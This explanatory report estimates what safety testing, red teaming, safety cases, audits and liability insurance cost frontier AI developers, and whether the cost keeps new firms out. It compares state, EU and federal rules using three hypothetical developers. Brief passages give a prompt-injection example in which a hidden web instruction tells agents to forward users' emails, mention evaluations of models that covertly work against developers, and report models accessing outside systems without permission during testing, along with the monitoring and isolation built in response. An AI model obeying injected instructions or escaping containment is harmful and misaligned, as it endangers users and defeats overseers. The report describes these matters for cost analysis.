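# What safety testing, audits and liability insurance cost frontier AI developers, and whether the cost keeps new firms out

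## The costs to be estimated and the firms that bear them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its assurance cost is what it spends on testing, red teaming (paying people to attack its own models), safety cases (written reasons for thinking a model is safe enough), outside audits of those reasons, and liability insurance, plus the cost of any delay these cause. The law requires some of this spending, and customers or investors ask for the rest.

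The amounts matter for competition as well as for safety. A bill that a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice might use up a start-up's first year of sales, and if enough start-ups stay away for that reason, the incumbents keep the market to themselves. Few of the prices are public, so looking them up can't settle whether this happens. It therefore helps to mark each figure as observed (recorded in a filing, contract or published price), estimated by a named source, or assumed for illustration.

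### The terms

The definition of a frontier AI developer is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and counts a company as a developer if it trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends one, for example by training it further. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) excludes "downstream" firms, which build products on another company's system. Legislators tend to use numerical thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets them for the computing power used in training and, for its heavier duties, the company's revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A firm that stops improving its systems drops out of a capability-based definition in about a year, but a model above a fixed compute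 threshold stays above it until someone changes the threshold.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model cause harm or break its rules. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a web page that tells AI agents to forward the user's emails to a stranger, then check whether an agent obeys. A developer can use its own staff for this or hire an outside firm. One such firm, Gray Swan (2026), runs private evaluations for AI labs and says it can draw on automated attack tools and a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers.

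A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation had them long before AI did. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can reach. Its objective is a number: less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, consultations with experts and a report from outside red-teamers. There are conditions too: once later improvements use up a stated safety margin, the developer has to write a new case. (The sketch only shows the form; Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a case like this would be sound.)

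Current practice still falls short of full safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, meaning training by trial and reward, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that in older industries these documents can grow long and the work on them lasts as long as the system does. A cost estimate that covers only the first draft will probably be too low.

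In a third-party audit, an independent body checks a developer's safety claims or its compliance with the law. Anthropic has gone furthest, through its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic may demand narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, and it compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed up four outside evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* in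 the newsletter thezvi. That makes 24 person-months of work, a figure that helps in estimating the cost. This is arguably not an audit in the strict sense, since Apollo will test four claims about a single danger (models that covertly work against their developers), while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company against set standards.

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes to other people. The policyholder pays a premium, usually for one year, and the insurer covers damages up to a limit. Jean Eaglesham of the Wall Street Journal reports in *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Hindustan Times) that Munich Re, a reinsurer, sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. Cover that explicitly includes AI losses is called affirmative. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are instead covered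 by policies that neither name nor exclude AI, which is known as silent cover. Eaglesham also notes that insurers often run simulation tests on a model before they cover it, which amounts to a de facto audit. A cost estimate should therefore avoid counting those tests under both insurance and audits.

### Two ways into the market, and three firms

A firm new to the market for AI models can enter it in two ways. It can train its own frontier model, which takes enormous computing power, or it can build on a model that someone else has trained, for instance by adapting an open model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. A rule that keeps out firms training frontier models may not affect firms that build on existing ones. The reverse can happen if a rule covers small firms that only adapt models.

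Three illustrative developers make the difference concrete. None of them is a real company.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Large incumbent | New firm training its own frontier model | Small firm adapting others' open models |
| Yearly revenue | $35 billion | $100 million | $5 million |
| Assets | $130 billion (liquid) | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Status of the figures | Rounded from observed ones | Assumed | Assumed |

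Developer A's finances are close to those Anthropic reported for the autumn of 2026. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion for January to September 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Revenue was therefore about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and a little over $35 billion in the twelve months to the end of September 2026. On that date Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments.

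That cash total predates the company's stock-market listing in November, from which Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion more, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Much of the cash already held is committed. CNN Chile puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Developer A is also rich even for an incumbent, since only two companies outside banking had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

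Developer B is roughly comparable to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Its revenue of $100 million falls between the $41 million and $386 million that Financial Express gives for Anthropic in those years. Anthropic's operating loss in 2023 was $551 million. If B lost money at that rate, its $1 billion would last less than two years, and each month spent waiting for a test result would cost it about $46 million in addition to the tester's fee.

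Even this may overstate B's ability to pay for frontier training. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, B's entire assets would last about two weeks. The comparison is rough, since much of Anthropic's computing presumably serves customers rather than training models. Still, B would have to be unusually frugal, or able to raise much more money, to train a frontier model at all. If it can't pay for the computing, assurance costs are not what keeps it out.

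Developer C doesn't face that problem, because someone else paid for the training. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and C neither controls that audit nor could easily afford to commission it. Under their definition, a company that significantly extends a frontier model by further training is itself a developer, so C might become one through its normal work. Their auditing proposals, however, mostly concern models whose parameters stay private.

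### Four kinds of cost

The same total can weigh very differently on these firms, depending on what makes it grow.

Some costs are fixed per firm. California requires a large frontier developer to publish a company-wide framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it at least once a year, regardless of how many models or customers the developer has. One such document can serve several legal systems. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that covers both the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

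Other costs are fixed per model. The California law requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish a safety framework, which applies to a whole organization, from a safety case, which applies to one system. These costs depend on the number of releases, so a developer that sells one model writes one safety case whether it has ten customers or a million.

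Other costs rise with sales. Staff who review suspicious conversations have more to read when more people use the product, and insurers commonly charge more for liability cover when the policyholder sells more.

Finally, some costs rise with risk. If a model plainly cannot do serious harm, its developer need only make that case. For a more dangerous model, the developer has to show that the safeguards work, which takes more evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to cost more at higher levels of assurance, where auditors accept fewer claims without checking them and try to rule out deception as well as honest error.

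A single audit can include all four kinds of cost. The audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would include periodic reviews of a company's governance (a cost per firm), a response to each major release (a cost per model), and continuous monitoring of the deployed product (a cost that depends partly on sales). It would also be more thorough when the stakes are higher. An estimate that treats the audit as one cost and scales it by revenue will be wrong for both large and small firms.

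The reason is plain division. Suppose, as a pure assumption, that a duty costs every firm $1 million a year.

| A fixed cost of $1 million as a share of | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 0.003% | 1% | 20% |
| Assets | 0.0008% | 0.1% | 5% |

More generally, let *R* be yearly revenue, *F* the cost per firm, *M* the cost per model, *n* the number of models released in a year, *s* the cost that rises with sales as a fraction of revenue, and *K* the cost that rises with risk. Assurance cost as a share of revenue is then

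(*F* + *nM* + *K*) / *R* + *s*

Only *s* takes the same share of revenue from every developer. This example again uses invented figures, with *F* at $1 million, *M* at $2 million and *s* at 0.1%, and leaves out *K* for now. If Developer A releases five models in a year, it pays $46 million, or 0.13% of its revenue. Developer B releases one model and pays $3.1 million, or 3.1% of its revenue. B's share is more than twenty times A's, although A pays about fifteen times as much in dollars.

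*K* is harder to classify. For a small firm at the frontier, it probably behaves more like a fixed cost than like a sales cost. B has fewer users and so fewer chances for something to go wrong, but if its model is nearly as capable as A's, a single criminal with access to it could do nearly as much damage, regardless of B's revenue. For C, it depends on what C adds to the open model and whom it sells to.

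For a young developer funded by investors, whether later sales will repay early spending can matter more than current revenue. The assumed $1 million would have been 2.4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 but only 0.26% in 2024. A firm that expects to grow that fast can bear a first-year cost that is high relative to its revenue, but few firms grow that fast. Assets also matter because they limit what a firm can pay out. Anthropic's 2025 results included a $1.5 billion settlement in the Bartz copyright case, which is more than Developer B's total assets. A firm that cannot pay a judgment of that size is judgment-proof, which changes its incentives to buy insurance.

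The estimate has four steps, taken in order. The first is to find out which duties each developer has under laws and contracts, because a safety case that nobody requires of Developer C belongs in C's total only if C would write one anyway. The second is to estimate the cost of each item, including damages and insurance, and split it into the four kinds. The third is to add up the items for each firm. The last is to ask whether the total would keep out a firm that could otherwise have raised the money and bought the computing.

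## Finding which duties apply to a developer of a given size

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and the three laws share much of their wording. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the expensive duties apply to large frontier developers. The European Union's threshold is based on compute alone and is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

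A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Newer chips would probably make the run cheaper.

### The state laws

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each release. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, lists seven items for the report, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer can include these in the technical document it already publishes with the model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. California allows 15 days to report an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which in practice means having someone on call.

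The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also play one of a few roles in the incident, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. Bad medical advice and copyright infringement fall outside the definition, although both can lead to large damages in court.

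A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a company-wide risk framework, summarize its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. California and Illinois also require it to give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously.

None of these laws prescribes a particular test or requires a safety case by name. The developer's framework has to describe its approach to "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum number of outside tests. Because the developer faces a penalty if it breaks its own framework, how much testing the law requires depends largely on what the developer has promised. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little testing.

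Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. It sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

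The audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. The audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would also examine whether the developer's safety claims are true. It should therefore cost more, and the price of either audit is a poor estimate of the price of the other.

The laws also take effect at different times. California's is already in force. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the state's RAISE Act, sets a start date of January 1, 2027. MeriTalk, citing the governor's press release, gives the same date for the Illinois law, but only some duties begin then. Large developers must register from that day but don't need the framework until 2028.

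Registration costs money because New York and Illinois both charge large frontier developers a pro rata share of the cost of running the law. Neither state specifies how to calculate the shares. For illustration, if administration cost $6 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a firm just over the revenue threshold and 0.003% for Developer A. If the states split the cost in proportion to revenue instead, each developer would pay the same percentage. New York's regulator may also add reporting requirements by rule, so the cost there can rise without a new statute.

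Penalties are modest. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to get an audit counts as a violation in Illinois, so if an audit cost much more than $3 million, a developer willing to break the law might save money by skipping it, though it would face publicity and a lawsuit from the attorney general.

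The penalty clauses name only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law, but these statutes set no fine for that. (California does let employees of any frontier developer sue over retaliation.)

### California's rules for auditors

A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version has no audit requirement. California instead passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026.

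SB 813 creates an official status for AI auditors, the "independent verification organization". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to work out who qualifies. No developer has to hire such an auditor, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. But hiring one may help a developer that is sued over harm from an AI system, because an audit under the law's standards is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. This benefit is greater for developers that expect lawsuits and have assets to lose.

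California's AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state without registering, and registered auditors must pay a yearly fee and meet independence standards. Auditors bear these duties but may pass the expense on to their clients. The rule could also reduce the supply of auditors, at least at first. Illinois requires its first audits a year before California's registration requirement begins.

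### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (roughly, red teaming), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

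Signing the EU's Code of Practice is optional, but it gives developers a recognized way to comply. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Small and mid-sized firms can comply in simpler ways, such as being exempt from some reporting commitments, but they still have to evaluate their models. The concession mostly saves them paperwork, which probably costs less than the evaluations.

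The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory may therefore pay for an auditor before the Illinois duty begins. If the same auditor later does the work for both the accord and the Illinois duty, an estimate should not count its fee twice.

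### What Congress might change

A federal law could replace much of the state legislation, but none has passed. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop states from regulating AI development. The administration had already created a task force to challenge state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that, by the end of November, the main attempts to override state laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, found no comprehensive federal law as of December 2.

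The proposals in Congress would both add and remove costs. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would require twice as many audits as Illinois does and set far heavier penalties.

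The same two members also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, however, Trahan called for a version that would leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find that the next Congress's AI policy is still unclear. For now, enacted laws are the better basis for an estimate, with two audits a year as an alternative scenario. If a federal audit became mandatory, Illinois could accept it in place of its own, since its Act lets developers comply through equivalent federal rules.

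The technology industry argues for a single national law partly because of the effect on small firms. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, warned that inconsistent state rules especially burden smaller businesses. His examples came from online safety, such as conflicting laws on age verification, and he may well be right about that field. The argument is less convincing for the frontier laws, because the states have copied one another closely and exempt firms below $500 million from most of the compliance work.

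### The regimes compared

| Regime | Compute threshold (operations) | Revenue threshold | Testing | Audit | Insurance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ | $500 million for heavier duties | Set by developer's own framework | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | 10²⁶ | $500 million for heavier duties | Set by developer's own framework | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
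| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | 10²⁶ | $500 million for heavier duties | Set by developer's own framework | Yearly | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (phased in by 2029) | None | None | None | Voluntary for developers | None | None for developers |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models (fines since August 2026) | 10²⁵ | None | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Outside evaluators for Code signatories | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
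| White House accord (September 2026) | None; six signatories | None | Internal controls | External auditor | None reported | None; voluntary |

None of these laws requires a frontier developer to buy liability insurance. The closest is a clause of the EU Act that requires insurance for the bodies that certify certain high-risk AI systems, but not for the companies that train the models. Developers that buy liability insurance do so because a customer or investor asked for it, or because they wanted it themselves.

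### Developers A, B and C

Developer A must meet every requirement in the table except the voluntary items. One framework can probably serve all the states with small changes, but A has to register twice and send risk summaries to three state agencies. If it releases five models a year, it also has to publish five sets of risk assessments. From 2028 it pays for one audit a year. The state penalties are unlikely to deter A, since $3 million is about 45 minutes of its $35 billion annual revenue. The European maximum, 3% of turnover, would be about $1.05 billion.

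Developer B has $100 million in revenue, and we assume its model used more than 10²⁶ operations. In the United States, it must publish the short transparency report, report incidents and respect the whistleblower rules, but it needs no framework or audit. In Europe, B has the same core duties as A if it offers its model there, though it may get the Code's easier terms, which extend to firms with fewer than 750 staff and turnover up to €150 million. B is small enough that its maximum fine is €15 million rather than 3% of turnover. That is at least 15% of its revenue if a euro is worth at least a dollar, so B's maximum fine is at least five times as high as A's relative to revenue.

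Nearly all of these duties fall away for Developer C, which adapts open models. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, and fine-tuning someone else's model uses far less. Illinois has a slightly looser definition, which counts the original training run towards the model's total but doesn't clearly state who must have done that run, so C might qualify on a literal reading. Even then it would have to meet only the short report requirement and the other light duties, none of which carries a fine.

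Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations, a third would cost about $4.6 million at the prices assumed above. That is nearly all of C's yearly revenue, so C could cross the threshold only deliberately. The laws thus place fewer duties on C than they would if they used Brundage and colleagues' definition.

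### Revenue or compute

The choice of threshold can decide which duties apply to a developer, as in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the law originally applied to developers of frontier models that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power. Developer B would have passed that amount with a single $140 million run. The legislature then changed the test to $500 million in revenue, so the heavier duties no longer applied to B, although its model was the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million, or 30% of B's annual revenue, to $3 million.

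Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that benefits when laws exempt the start-ups it invests in, favors revenue thresholds. There is a reasonable argument for them. A young AI company pays for computing long before it earns much, so a compute threshold imposes the full set of duties when the company can least afford them. If the price of computing halves, the $140 million run also drops to $70 million and more small firms cross the threshold, even though legislators may have meant to cover only the largest companies. Revenue already appears in a company's accounts, while outsiders have trouble checking how many operations a training run used.

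One objection to a revenue threshold is that revenue has little to do with danger. If B's model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can do so even when B has only a hundred paying customers. A developer that gives its model away may have almost no revenue and millions of users. In its findings in SB 53, California's legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then need further legislation. It refers there to sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue threshold also spares small companies at the frontier.

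Compute is also only a rough measure of danger. Better training methods can produce the same capability from fewer operations, and a large model may be harmless. But compute is at least a property of the model, unlike revenue, which indicates how much the company can pay.

By requiring both, the states put the costs on firms that can bear them and leave a gap for firms like B. A middle course would require serious testing of every frontier model and save the quarterly summaries and governance audits for large firms. The EU's approach is fairly close to this, although its fines are hard on small developers. B would still face a real bill under the middle course, because the cost of testing each model doesn't shrink with the developer's revenue.

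Starting no later than January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that a law will apply to them. Next year's revenue is harder for a company to predict than its computing power, which it can plan.

### The cliff at $500 million

A firm with $499 million in revenue is exempt from the framework, the published risk assessments, the quarterly summaries, the registration fees and the Illinois audit. If its revenue rises by $2 million, all of these requirements apply the next year. Economists use the term "cliff" or "notch" when a small increase in size causes a large increase in cost, which can give a firm a reason to stop growing.

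How strong a reason depends on the profit that growth brings. Let *D* be the yearly cost of the extra duties and *g* the share of each additional dollar of sales that remains after the cost of serving the customer. Growing past the line pays as soon as the additional sales exceed

*D* / *g*

If *D* is $4 million and *g* is 40%, a firm at $499 million needs $10 million of extra sales to break even, which is growth of only about 2%. It would be worse off ending the year at $505 million than staying at $499 million, but clearly better off at $520 million, which takes growth of about 4%. If *g* were 5%, the firm would need $80 million of extra sales, or growth of 16%, and would have a stronger reason to hold back sales.

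Few frontier developers are likely to be in that position. Anthropic went from below the threshold in 2024 to about nine times the threshold in 2025, and staying under $500 million would have meant giving up more than $4 billion in sales. A firm near the threshold is more likely to delay crossing it than to stop growing. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, moving a few large sales from December to January, where accounting rules allow it, could postpone the duties by a year.

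A developer can't get under the revenue threshold by splitting in two, because the laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer or carmaker therefore counts as large even if it has never sold anything, so the exemption helps independent start-ups more than new entrants with a large parent company. The laws don't normally count a minority investor's revenue, because the investor doesn't control the company.

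Developer B's annual sales would have to grow fivefold, to $500 million, to reach the revenue threshold. The assumed $4 million cost of the duties would then be 0.8% of its revenue, compared with 4% if they applied today. The threshold therefore postpones much of the cost of American state law until B has the sales to pay for it, while the European duties apply from the day B offers its model in the EU.

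## Costing tests, red teaming and a safety case

An estimate of testing costs starts with the number of tasks, the number of times the model attempts each one, and the amount of computing each attempt takes. It then adds the cost of staff and secure equipment.

Testing cost = *t* × *r* × *v* × *c* × (1 + *m*) + *L* + *H* + *E*

Here *t* is the number of tasks, *r* the number of runs per task, *v* the number of versions of the model, and *c* the computing cost of one run. *m* is the extra computing needed to monitor the model while it works, as a fraction of the computing the model itself uses. *L* is the cost of specialists and red-teamers, *H* the cost of a human comparison group, and *E* the cost of a secure test environment. Testers usually want at least two versions of a model, including one without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around them.

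### What a run costs

The cost of running a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) varies enormously. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined results from several benchmarks with the prices of AI models from April 2024 to November 2025. For the best-value models, the median cost of a full pass through GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was eight cents. By contrast, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3-high model on the ARC-AGI puzzles in late 2024.

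Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about five to ten per year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of three to 18. Both can happen because the newest models generate far more text before they answer. If text becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much of it, that answer costs ten times as much.

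Developer B should therefore expect its cost per run to rise from one model to the next, while a firm content to stay a year or two behind the frontier can expect its cost to fall. The range of three to 18 is uncertain because the samples of record-setting models are tiny (seven for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks) and none of the benchmarks tests for dangerous abilities. The figures also use list prices, but a developer runs its own model at cost, so it should pay less than an outside tester.

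A mathematics benchmark offers better price data for long tasks, which matter most in safety testing. The research nonprofit Epoch AI gave each of five AI models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A run of the whole benchmark cost roughly $20,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

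Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Every successful attempt at those three cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384, so Astra would probably have looked unable to solve them under the original cap. All the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

Developers hope that safety testers will fail to get harmful output from a model, but that failure is weak evidence of safety if the testing budget was small. A tester who stops after spending $300 does not know what a criminal could get from the model for $1,000.

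Repetition matters for a similar reason. If a model succeeds on a given run with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *r* runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)ʳ

Astra solved two of the extra problems in one attempt out of three. A tester would miss an ability like that two times in three with a single run, but only 4% of the time with eight runs. If the model succeeds once in a hundred runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a success. Epoch AI repeats many of its benchmarks eight to 16 times, according to Gundlach and colleagues, which is enough to detect common abilities but not rare ones.

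### A worked example

Suppose Developer B tests the one model it releases this year. It takes 300 tasks from existing collections and runs each ten times with the model's safeguards and ten times without, for a total of 6,000 runs. Every figure in the table is an assumption except the 20% for monitoring, which comes from an OpenAI estimate.

| Item | Quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 6,000 runs at $50, plus 20% for monitoring | $360,000 |
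| Specialist staff | 20 staff-months at $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Outside red-teamers | 200 days at $1,500 | $300,000 |
| Human comparison group | 60 people at $4,000 | $240,000 |
| Secure environment | 12 staff-months at $25,000, plus $100,000 of equipment | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,800,000** |

The total is 1.8% of B's revenue and about 1.3% of the cost of the $140 million training run assumed earlier. Computing accounts for only a fifth of the total. A real estimate would use a quotation from a red-teaming firm instead of the assumed day rate.

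Computing, now a small item, may become a large one. If the cost per run tripled by B's next model, the total would be $2.5 million. If it rose 18-fold, the total would be $7.9 million, more than four-fifths of it for computing. B could reduce the cost by running each task fewer times, but that would weaken its evidence. A firm that only needs to test a model as capable as this year's would pay about $1.5 million in total if the cost of running that model fell fivefold.

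Studies with a human comparison group can cost even more. Some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet, so that testers can measure what the model adds. If 10% of people succeed without the model, a study with 30 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5% significance level, only if the model raises the success rate to about 40%. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 680 people in each group and cost $5.4 million in total. Halving the effect that a study must detect roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs.

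Legislators can therefore add millions to the cost of testing by the threshold they choose. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) sketches a bill that would cover models able to raise an untrained person's chance of success at a dangerous biological task by 50%, for example from 10% to 15%. The 50% figure is a placeholder, but anyone drafting a real law would have to choose one.

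The example also assumes that somebody else has written the tasks, and good tasks take a lot of skilled work to write. Each problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an older Epoch AI benchmark, took a mathematics professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to write, according to Digital Applied (2026). At three weeks per problem and the staff rate assumed above, the 50 original problems in that tier would have cost about $870,000. In June 2026 Epoch AI then had to correct 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and remove 12 others.

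Public tests also become less useful over time. By late October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, according to Epoch AI, and the published solutions will eventually end up in training data. A later model could then pass because it was trained on the answers. A large developer can afford to write its own tests and keep them secret, while B may have to share tests with other firms or rely on an outside evaluator's.

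A developer also has to add tests when it finds that the old ones missed something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A testing budget probably needs a reserve for this work.

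The budget of an independent evaluator offers a rough check on these numbers. METR, the non-profit whose researchers work inside Anthropic, had expenses of $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a third-party profile rather than METR's own accounts. At the assumed staff rate, that would pay for 27 full-time specialists and nothing else. A standing team of that size would cost B about 8% of its revenue. Dividing METR's budget by the number of models it tests would give a misleading price per model, because METR also does research.

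Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for computing alone. That would pay for about 30 runs of the Erdős benchmark at its original cap, or fewer than three rounds of Epoch AI's more thorough attempts with Astra.

### Keeping the model contained

During tests in 2026, AI models from several developers accessed outside computer systems without permission. By September, Anthropic alone had disclosed four such cases, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. An ordinary office network is therefore no longer safe for testing a frontier model that can write and run code.

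OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from tightening security around its models but gives no dollar amount. The company now runs model-written code in more strongly isolated environments and has separated higher-risk work from the internet, so that one compromised system doesn't by itself give a model a way out. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and is building automated attacks to test the barriers continuously.

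OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

In the worked example, the 20% comes to only $60,000 because testing uses little computing. But OpenAI also monitors reinforcement learning whenever the model has access to tools. If B spent $20 million of its training budget on such runs, monitoring them at the same rate would cost another $4 million, more than twice the cost of all the tests in the table. An estimate that includes monitoring only during tests could miss most of the cost of monitoring.

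The cost of monitoring grows with the amount of computing, so it takes up a similar share of large and small developers' budgets. The cost of isolation, however, is mostly fixed. Developer B needs a secure environment whether it tests one model or five, while Developer A can spread the expense over more releases.

Staffing the alarm is another fixed cost. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees. Allowing for holidays, B might need five, which would cost $1.5 million a year at the assumed rate. B could save much of this by having engineers do other work while on call, or by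 running risky tests only in office hours.

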